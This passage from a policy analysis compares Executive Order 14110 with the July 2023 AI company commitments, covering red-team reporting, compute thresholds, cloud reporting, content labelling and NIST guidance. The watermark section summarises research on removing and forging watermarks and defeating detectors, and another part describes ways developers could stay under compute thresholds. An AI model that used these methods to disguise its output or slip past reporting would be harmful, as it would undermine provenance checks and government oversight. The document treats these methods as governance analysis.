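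Good Morning America went further, reporting that AI companies "must conduct safety tests" and that the government could force a company to improve a product or abandon it if the results were worrying. Section 4.2 gives the government neither power. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* correctly noted that the government could not block the sale of a model that had done badly in tests, though it suggested that poor results might put off large customers such as the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) also accurately described the duty as one to "disclose details" about training and safety testing.

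The administration's own publicity caused some of the confusion. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the fact sheet for the order, said that companies would share the results of "all red-team safety tests" and that this would make AI systems safe before their release. But the interim clause covered tests on only four subjects, and the reporting clauses set no deadline tied to a model's release, although Buchanan also told his interviewer that companies would have to hand over their results before release.

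White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that "the companies can't grade their own homework here", according to *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*, a report carried by Michigan Public. The interim clause still let companies do almost that, since they chose the tests, ran them and described the results to the government. The July commitments were stricter on this point because the first pledge called for testing by independent experts.

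The more cautious accounts have held up better. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that the order "builds on" the commitments and would require developers to share test results. The fact sheet was more qualified, describing the order as building on "work that led to" the commitments. But the stronger claim, that the order required testing, outlasted the order. As late as May 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that Biden had used the DPA "to require AI model testing". Their article argued that the same act would not support a compulsory review of AI models.

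### Pledges that created no duty for companies

The order did not require developers to do four things that companies had promised: paying outsiders to find flaws, publishing reports on their models, exchanging information with one another and researching societal risks. For most of these, it gave a related task to a government agency.

The exception is the bounty pledge, because the order contains no bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in AI models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) treats the pledge as building on the companies' internal security work by bringing in outsiders. The order's closest provision, in section 4.3, instead has the Defense and Homeland Security departments try out AI as a tool for finding flaws in government software. The law firm Pillsbury pointed to a 2023 bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement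 Act, that would have set up AI bug bounty programmes.

The sixth pledge and the order both covered the results of adversarial tests, but the pledge promised public reports, while the order required reports to the government. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) refers to the order's "transparency requirements" for some developers, but the Commerce Department normally keeps information collected under the DPA confidential. A researcher or customer who wanted to know a model's weaknesses still depended on the voluntary pledge. Buchanan thought the pledge was working, and cited the lengthy reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published with their major models.

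In section 8 of the order, Biden encouraged but did not require independent regulators to consider clarifying what they expected on the "transparency of AI models". The firmer publication requirements applied to federal agencies, which had to report publicly on whether they were following the White House budget office's guidance on AI.

The order contained even less on information sharing between companies. It set up an AI Safety and Security Board with members from industry, but the board's job was to advise the Homeland Security Secretary and operators of critical infrastructure. Section 5.2 also provided for a programme to share information with developers about intellectual property theft. Neither would have given one laboratory a way to warn another that users had found a new method of getting past a model's safeguards, which is the kind of exchange the second July pledge was meant to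 cover.

The order covers societal risk at much greater length than the pledges do, but it gives the work to different people. The July text asked developers to study bias and privacy. The order directed the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on privacy technology, and the Labor and Housing departments to write guidance on discrimination by employers and landlords who use AI. This moved attention from the companies that build models to the organisations that use them. But Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University told NPR that the order lacked any specific mandate to enforce the rules on AI in hiring.

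Section 10.1 reflects the testing pledge more fully than any other section except 4.2. It required the budget office's guidance to include recommendations to agencies on "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI" and on safeguards against discriminatory or deceptive outputs. The interim reporting clause omits outside testers and societal risks, but section 10.1 covers both as advice to the government about its own systems. The same list recommends independent checks on vendors' claims about their products, and the budget office had to find a way to align agencies' contracts with the guidance. A company selling AI to the government could thus have come under pressure to accept outside testing as a condition of the sale, though a company with no federal customers would not have.

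## Where the computing thresholds came from and what they covered

The July commitments defined their scope by comparing each new model with the most powerful ones already on the market. Executive Order 14110 instead used numbers that a developer could calculate before training began. In section 4.2(b), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The Federal Register text gives interim thresholds that applied until the Secretary did so, and a similar interim test for cloud customers.

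| Subject | Interim threshold in the order | July commitments |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More powerful than "the current industry frontier" |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training | No separate test |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second | No pledge |
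| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the test above | No pledge |

The White House's July text contains no figures for computing and no pledges on data centres or cloud customers, although three of the first seven signatories (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) run the world's largest cloud services.

The model threshold of 10^26 operations is the total computation used in training, whereas the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is a rate. Both the trade publication CIO Dive and *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by KSL, mistakenly gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a rate at which a training run of 10^26 operations would take one second.

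### A model just under the threshold

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard rule for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change, which gives the factor of six.

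Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This model falls 10% short of the general threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it under the interim test. Trained on about 33.3 trillion tokens, it would have reached 10^26 operations.

In this formula, "parameters" means only those the model uses for each token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 500 billion for each token would also have a total of 9 × 10^25.

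How to count later stages of training is less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many practice answers and then adjusts its parameters according to how good they were. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the operations used both to produce those answers and to learn from them. The order refers only to the computing power used to train a model and does not specify whether practice answers count. For the model in the example, reinforcement learning that added slightly more than 10^25 operations, or about 11%, would have put it over the order's threshold.

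The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower. By the same rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Tim Fist, writing in the Center for New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2023), explained that the lower figure was meant to cover narrow biological models as well as general-purpose ones. But the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and a specialised protein model could exceed the threshold without meeting either condition.

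Fist supported the lower threshold by citing a drug-discovery system that researchers had run "in reverse". According to Anderljung and colleagues, that system identified more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The example is a good reason to worry about narrow models, but the biological threshold would not have applied to this system because it worked with small chemical molecules, not biological sequences.

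### Reporting the clusters

The cluster reporting requirement applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, whether or not they trained AI models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power to the government.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in:

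10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their maximum, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. At 40% utilisation, the same training run would take about 29 days. Fist assumed 30% and got about 40 days. He estimated that a cluster at the threshold would need around 50,000 of the best chips available in 2023 and would have about three times the capacity OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4.

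Alstott had suggested reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. At Fist's implied speed per chip, 10,000 chips could perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the order's threshold for clusters. At 40% utilisation, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in less than five months. The order therefore left out some clusters that could train a model large enough to be reported, although the model's developer would still have had to report the training.

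The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on the precision of the operations counted. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Fist's estimate of 50,000 chips matches the 8-bit speed. At the 16-bit speed, a cluster would need about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. The order counts both integer and floating-point operations but doesn't say which level of precision to use. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists uncertainty over how to count operations among the weaknesses of such rules.

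Cluster reports could have given officials a rough check on developers' claims, because a cluster's capacity limits what anyone can train on it in a given time. But a large cluster may serve thousands of customers, and its size alone does not show what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the order nor the European Union's AI Act set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. The government would have relied on companies' honesty and on the penalties for ignoring a compulsory request.

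### The origin of 10^26

The order introduced the "first living example of a compute threshold", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), but the figure it used had already been published. In a July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous. They used the same figure for a possible exemption, so that small companies and academic researchers would know the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that training at that scale would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone.

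The white paper did not recommend the figure. It made no definite recommendation and described a second approach, in which a regulator would compare each new model with the most capable ones already shown to be safe. It expressed doubt that anyone could reliably tell in advance whether a new model would outperform an older one, since a better algorithm or dataset might matter more than size.

That comparison resembles the July scope clause, though the clause did not depend on whether anyone had shown the existing models to be safe. The idea of a numerical threshold was circulating in July, so the White House could have used one in the pledges. It used a comparison there and a number in the order, which is good evidence that the order's test for which models it covered did not develop out of the July one.

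When Alstott suggested 10^26 to the Senate in September, he described it as several times larger than any previous AI system. The same figure appeared in the order six weeks later. Given that sequence, the number plausibly passed from the white paper to RAND and then to the White House, but officials could also have reached it on their own.

White House officials wanted a threshold that would exclude existing models but apply to the next generation, according to Paul Scharre's account of a White House briefing, cited in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). A senior official also told reporters that no system then on the market would cross the threshold, CIO Dive reported. By most estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would have included it, so anyone with the same aim and a preference for round numbers would probably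 have chosen the next power of ten, 10^26.

The other thresholds are harder to trace. Alstott's testimony contains neither the biological figure nor the network speed. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition and suggested that more targeted rules might suit those models better. The order's biological threshold therefore departs from their white paper.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

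Section 4.2(c) dealt with rented computing power. In it, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train certain large AI models. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to provide the same information to the American company, which would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

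Section 4.2(d) gave the department 180 days to propose rules on how foreign resellers should check their customers' identities. The required records included names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers used to access their accounts. The department could exempt resellers that followed good security practices.

Both provisions added to the programme that Trump began with Executive Order 13984. That order relied on the national emergency over foreign hacking that Barack Obama declared in 2015, so section 4.2(c) covered only models that someone could use in malicious cyber activity.

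The drafters again used computing power to decide which models those were, but added a condition. A cloud company would report a foreign customer only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the order's threshold. As Fist pointed out, a customer could avoid the report by using a smaller cluster for longer. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run would take about 58 days on a cluster with half the threshold capacity, compared with 29 days on one at the threshold. An American developer had to report the model regardless of the cluster's size.

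Fist estimated that American companies had at least 70% of the world market for this kind of cloud service, so the government could have learned a good deal about AI development abroad from the reports. But the order gave it no power to block sales. An opinion article in DC Journal complained about this and cited Falcon 180B, a large language model that the United Arab Emirates had trained on computers rented from Amazon. That training run would not have triggered even a report. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

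On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published a proposed rule for American cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as the earlier Executive Order 13984 had envisaged, and to report the training runs described in Executive Order 14110.

### How many models have passed 10^26

No publicly known finished model reached the general threshold for more than a year after the signing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024, found no model above 10^26 operations and one that appeared to be above the biological threshold. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no model had been officially reported at 10^26 operations by July 2024.

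The first model above the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Grok 3 is the earliest model above that threshold in the database behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take more than two months even on a cluster with twice the order's threshold capacity. xAI therefore almost certainly began training Grok 3 while the order was in force, and the order covered training in progress as well as finished models.

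By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It estimated that only two of them, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. It put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but called that estimate speculative and thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. It gave no estimate for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two models may have exceeded 10^26.

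The same list suggests that the July commitments covered some models that the order's threshold missed. If "the current industry frontier" meant the models of July 2023, five of the pledges would have applied to later models that outperformed GPT-4. Two likely examples are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released by signatories in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that each took less than 4 × 10^25 operations to train. It based those estimates on test scores, and when it checked this method, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would still leave both models below the order's threshold of 10^26.

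There are projections for 2026 but no reliable count. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its lower and upper scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. Epoch AI counted each major training run once and left out later versions built on the same model.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to checking the projections. Companies often treat training compute as proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). In September 2025 the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest a year later. But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since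 2020, so companies have probably trained larger models without publishing the compute they used. The order's reporting duty would have given the missing figures to the government, but not to the public.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it intends to buy for a planned model, but nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities the model will have. More compute also tends to produce more capable models. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a high threshold mainly affects developers that can afford to comply.

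Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that new dangers would probably appear first in models from the largest training runs, so those were the models to test. On this view, a threshold helps officials choose which models to examine but does not show that those models are dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* judged that the order used compute this way, to decide who should notify the government and which models deserved closer scrutiny.

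Even some supporters of compute thresholds think they are too crude for anything beyond initial screening. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded days after making the July 2023 commitments. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) described compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter, because they could miss dangerous small models and leave evaluators with too many harmless large ones to assess. The 166 experts questioned for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes.

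Critics doubted that compute was good enough even as a starting point. Sara Hooker led the research division of Cohere, which signed the pledges in September 2023. She wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, KSL reported. Cohere argued that a model's abilities also depend on its data and later improvements, while its risks depend partly on where people use it. A small model that helps decide who gets a loan could do more harm than a larger one that nobody has released.

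That argument is stronger against a rule that restricts models than against one that requires developers to report information. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under the order, the developer would have had to report the training but could have continued it. Covering a harmless model by mistake would have meant some extra paperwork for its developer and perhaps some worry about trade secrets. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepted that the thresholds were imprecise but told the Associated Press that this was a poor reason to do nothing.

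Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, and the interim thresholds did not guard against it. A developer could discover that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was good at designing biological weapons, and the interim thresholds would still not cover it. Capability tests could have been a second criterion for reporting. The order directed NIST to work on such tests but did not use them to decide who had to report.

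The divide between models above and below the threshold also gave developers a reason to stay just under it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warned that companies might seek similar performance with less compute, particularly if they feared that reports would expose trade secrets, as Henshall reported. Making a model smaller or training it on less data has a cost in performance, but there are ways to recover some of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that earlier researchers had identified:

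- Fine-tune a smaller model that someone has already trained.
- Reuse components from existing models.
- Expand an existing model into a larger one.
- Spend more compute when the model answers questions.

The last of these became much more important after 2023, as developers released models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. None of the rules it examined, including the order, imposed any duty based on compute used in this way. One option is to keep the threshold and add capability tests and monitoring after release. That seems sensible, but it would make a simple rule harder to apply, since officials would have to judge test results as well as count operations.

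Better algorithms pose a similar problem, because each year developers can achieve the same performance with less training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall over time to compensate. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise, so that it still affects only a few leading systems.

The two proposals reflect different aims. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less computing power to produce, while one meant to track the few most advanced developers should rise as their training runs grow. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists dangerous abilities, which points to the first aim, but officials' talk of the next generation points to the second. The drafters did not choose between these aims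 and left later changes to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department proposed new thresholds in September 2024.

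## From the labelling pledge to federal guidance on synthetic content

Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, the subject of the fifth July commitment. It had no computing threshold and did not need one, because it imposed no duty on AI developers. The companies had promised to build labelling systems, and Biden told the Commerce Department to study such systems and write guidance about them. He also told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on how federal agencies should label their own content.

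### What widened and what disappeared

In the White House's July text, the companies agreed to label audio and visual content from their public systems and to develop tools for checking whether a file came from one of them. They also agreed to work with standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

The promise to label content covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the companies set no date for developing one. A company whose watermark was not ready could therefore have released image generators that did not label their output without breaking the promise.

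The table compares the pledge with section 4.5 in the Federal Register text.

| | Fifth July commitment | Section 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The companies | The Commerce Department and the budget office |
| Kinds of content | Audio and visual | Images, video, audio and text |
| Labelling | Develop and use provenance data, watermarks or both | Report on the available methods, then write guidance |
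| Detection | Develop tools that recognise a company's own output | Cover methods for detecting synthetic content from any source |
| Abusive sexual imagery | Nothing | Cover ways to stop AI producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent |
| Genuine content | Work towards a framework for telling it apart from AI content | Cover ways to authenticate it, and tell agencies how to label and authenticate official content |

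The order's definition of synthetic content covers anything "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI", which is broad enough to include a photograph heavily altered with ordinary editing software.

The addition of official content was important because labels warn people about fakes only if the tool used to make them adds a label. A signature on a genuine government video helps people recognise it as real even when a fake version has no watermark.

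The order did not require companies to label anything, offer a checking tool or identify the model that produced an image. Biden had no obvious statutory authority to require labels. He could perhaps have made developers report on their labelling, as he did with the protection of model weights, but Section 4.2 does not require this. The drafters gave no reason, but labels on pictures, like tests for bias, would have been hard to connect with national defence.

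The two texts have similar aims. Biden wanted Americans to be "able to determine when content is generated using AI", and the companies wanted users to "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". But this similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because people in the field were using the same ideas well before July 2023. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a technical standard for provenance data.

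### NIST's report

The Commerce Department had 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send its report to the budget office and the national security adviser. NIST posted a draft for public comment on 29 April. The US AI Safety Institute announced the final version on 20 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. That was 147 days after the deadline, although the department could have submitted an unpublished version earlier.

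The summary in the final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) repeats the order's list of subjects almost word for word. The report mainly surveys methods, their weaknesses and the research still needed. It does not specify which methods companies should adopt.

### Metadata

One way to record provenance data is as metadata, either inside the content file or in a separate database linked to it. Anyone who copies the file can change or delete the metadata inside it, and social media platforms often remove such metadata, partly to protect users' privacy.

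A digital signature makes tampering easier to spot. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the content and its metadata. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. But the signature cannot show that the metadata was true. NIST gave the example of a camera that signs a photo after its own built-in AI has altered it.

The C2PA standard uses signatures of this kind. At the time of the report, its main evaluation was the coalition's own study of possible harms, and NIST suggested further testing of its security. Widespread use would depend on the makers of cameras, editing software and social media platforms supporting the same standard. Metadata works poorly for plain text because it is lost when someone copies the words into another document.

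### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can remain after a platform removes the metadata. In an image, it might be tiny changes to the pixels or a pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from.

One way to watermark text is to change how a language model chooses its words. At each step, a formula based on the preceding words divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model becomes more likely to choose green words. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a detector that has the formula can check whether the text contains more green words than expected.

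Suppose the two lists are equally long. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green words would be more than five standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-word text, 14 green words would be the same proportion but less than two standard deviations above the average, so they would be weak evidence.

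NIST reported that researchers had found ways to remove most current watermarks:

- **Images:** Adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up removes any watermark that leaves the pixels close to the original. Researchers have proved this mathematically and confirmed it in experiments. Watermarks that shape the whole process of generating an image may be harder to remove.
- **Text:** Having another model paraphrase a text repeatedly can cut detection rates to 20% for passages of about 225 words. In practical settings, paraphrasing had only a slight effect on texts longer than about 400 words.
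- **Audio and video:** Researchers had studied these less. Early work suggested that audio watermarks survived the kinds of distortion that their designers had trained them on, but not deliberate attacks.

Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one study, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to someone else's model 80% of the time. Most watermarking relies on separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone with the code can switch it off. This is a particular problem for companies such as Meta that let people download their models.

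The order also covered text, which NIST considered much harder to watermark than images or sound. Text has fewer places to hide a signal, and small changes to it are easier to notice. Some answers, such as the answer to "1 + 1", cannot be watermarked at all.

If each company keeps its promised checking tool private, someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try one tool after another. But publishing a tool lets attackers keep altering a file until the tool no longer detects the watermark.

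### Detectors

Other detectors look for signs that AI made something even if it has no watermark or metadata. These signs can include shadows that do not match the lighting, unnatural blinking or statistical patterns in the pixels. Developers keep improving AI generators, so a detector that works on one version may fail on the next.

The studies that NIST cited reported very uneven results.

| Content | Reported performance |
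|---|---|
| Images from generators that the detector had not trained on | 61% to 70% accuracy in a 2023 study, 50% to 62% in one from 2022 |
| Video | 62% to 99% accuracy in a 2023 survey |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% accuracy |
| Short texts | Little better than chance |
| Texts of about 750 words | About a 90% chance of scoring an AI text above a human one, falling to about 80% for the best detectors after paraphrasing |

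Even a fairly accurate detector can do harm by wrongly accusing people. If 100 of 1,000 student essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones would flag 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused students would be innocent. NIST noted that detectors flag English text by non-native speakers more often, and that universities had wrongly accused students of cheating based on such tools.

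People are not a reliable alternative. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly identified AI answers between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Two other studies found that people did no better than chance.

Labels can also mislead. In one experiment, people trusted even honest media less when they saw that its provenance information was incomplete or false than when they saw no provenance information. If that result holds more widely, a poor labelling system could do more harm than none.

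NIST concluded that no single method was a complete solution and that most might be "years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices". It suggested that combining a durable watermark with signed metadata could be useful, since the watermark would survive sharing and the metadata could carry more detail. The July pledge had allowed companies to use only one of the two.

### Abusive sexual imagery

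NIST moved furthest from the July pledge in responding to the order's request for ways to prevent abusive sexual imagery, because a label does little for the victim. NIST pointed out that people whose images are altered without their consent suffer humiliation whether or not the result is labelled. Offenders could also mark real abuse images as AI-generated to make an investigation less likely.

NIST therefore concentrated on stopping models from producing such images and people from spreading them. Developers can filter training data, block certain requests and check images before users see them. Platforms can share digital fingerprints of known abuse images so each can recognise copies.

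Each of these measures has limits. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images and captions, even though its creators had tried to remove sexual content. Removing all such material might still not prevent a model from generating it, because the model could combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Filters usually cannot tell whether the person in an intimate image consented. Testing also carries legal risk, because a company that tries to make its model produce illegal images may break the law if it succeeds.

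### The companies' systems in the report

AI 100-4 does not mention the July commitments, but it discusses several systems from companies that signed them, including Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, Meta's AudioSeal, OpenAI's tool for recognising images from DALL-E, and Adobe's use of C2PA in its Firefly image generator. NIST stressed that naming a product was not an endorsement, and described the OpenAI and Adobe examples as self-reported. Adobe also sent comments on the draft.

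The pledge could have influenced the report indirectly if it led companies to build or release these systems sooner. But NIST also relied heavily on academic research, and the order's list explains the choice of subjects better than the pledge.

### Contracts and official content

The labelling pledge came closest to becoming a requirement for companies through government contracts. Section 10.1 of the order required the budget office to give agencies recommendations on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI". The clause did not mention suppliers, but the budget office applied the idea to them in its March 2024 guidance to agencies on buying generative AI. According to Steptoe's *Administration releases guidance on federal use of AI*, the guidance covered requiring models to label their output reliably or establish its provenance, "as appropriate and technologically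 feasible".

OMB issued a second memo on 3 October 2024 (White House, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) told clients that contracts for generative AI "must include" requirements for markers identifying AI output, but the introduction to the memo, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), describes the additional practices for generative AI as "required or recommended". The Trump administration issued its own instructions on buying AI in April and December 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), so the 2024 memos are no longer current policy.

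The order's plan for official content did not get as far. Each step depended on the one before:

| Step | Latest date if each step took its full time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department report on methods | 26 June 2024 | NIST published AI 100-4 on 20 November 2024 |
| Commerce Department guidance on authentication and detection | 23 December 2024 | Unclear whether AI 100-4 also served as this guidance |
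| Budget office guidance on labelling official content | 21 June 2025 | No sign that it appeared before the revocation |
| Possible changes to federal purchasing rules | No deadline | No sign of any before the revocation |

The AI Safety Institute called AI 100-4 a "guidance report", which leaves its status under the order uncertain. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five months before the budget office's guidance was due. The last step was already weak, because the order only required the council responsible for the purchasing rules to "consider" amending them.

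The revocation did not automatically withdraw AI 100-4, which had never been binding. In July 2026, NIST's citation record still listed the November 2024 version of the report (Chandra, Dunietz et al., 2024). This suggests NIST had not revised it by then, although the record might not show a later withdrawal.

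## What NIST wrote on testing and misuse, 2024 to 2026

In the second July commitment, the companies agreed to work towards shared safety standards. The examples given were the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, and future standards on red-teaming. Three months later, Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. The pledge may have contributed to that instruction, or White House staff may have mentioned future standards because they already expected to ask for some.

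NIST's later guidance was not binding, but it resembles the pledges more closely than the order's reporting duties do. It covers outside testers, insider threats, bounties and public reports, most of which the binding part of the order omits.

### The tasks in section 4.1(a)

Section 4.1(a), in the Federal Register text, gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to carry out five tasks.

| Task | Main result | Form |
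|---|---|---|
| Write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | AI 600-1 | Final, July 2024 |
| Write a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework for AI models | SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 |
| Launch an initiative on evaluating and auditing harmful abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Appendices to AI 800-1 cover part of this | Draft, January 2025 |
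| Write guidelines for red-teaming, including guidelines on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | AI 800-1 | Drafts, July 2024 and January 2025 |
| Help provide testing environments | Dioptra covers part of this | Software, July 2024 |

NIST released five products on the day of the deadline, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Three were final documents, one was the first draft of AI 800-1, and one was Dioptra, a free program for testing AI software. Developers can use Dioptra to measure how much particular attacks worsen a system's performance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

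Of these documents, only AI 800-1 could have changed what companies had to tell the government. Section 4.2 of the order tied companies' red-teaming reports to the guidance due under section 4.1(a)(ii), and NIST wrote AI 800-1 under that clause. It wrote AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A under section 4.1(a)(i), which the reporting clause does not mention.

AI 800-1 was also the one that NIST had not finished when Trump revoked the order, so the temporary list of four test subjects probably remained in force until then. A draft still open for comment would have been a poor basis for a legal requirement, though someone could argue that it already counted as guidance.

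### AI 600-1, the generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile, applies the general framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST describes twelve risks and suggests actions for dealing with them, arranged under the framework's four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

Some of the twelve risks also appear in the first July pledge, including bias, cyberattacks and help with chemical and biological weapons. The pledge leaves out others, such as environmental damage, copyright infringement and users' emotional attachment to chatbots. The list also includes "confabulation", NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

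Self-replication is in the July pledge and the order's temporary list but is not one of NIST's twelve risks. NIST probably omitted it because the profile covers only risks with existing evidence, not speculative risks from more advanced systems. A footnote in the profile quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the part about dangerous abilities.

NIST cited research, including studies by OpenAI and RAND, that found language models gave little help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It applied that finding only to the models available at the time and recommended continued monitoring.

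The suggested actions go further than the pledges on what should happen after a test. Take a company that is about to develop a highly capable model. NIST suggests that it should:

- write a plan beforehand for testing the model periodically for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities;
- set minimum standards that the model must meet before the company approves its release;
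- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.

The July text has no equivalent of the second and third actions. A company could have tested a model, found a serious danger, published the result and released the model anyway without breaking its testing or reporting pledges.

The July 2023 commitments emphasised independent experts for red-teaming. NIST also took a broader view, describing four arrangements: red-teaming by experts, by members of the public, by a mixture of the two, and by people working with AI. It thought ordinary users could contribute their own experience, particularly in large groups, while subjects such as medicine or biotechnology needed experts.

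NIST said it wrote the profile because of the order, and it drew on a public working group that focused on governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. The last three overlap with pledges, but they were also common subjects in AI policy by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that the pledges shaped the profile.

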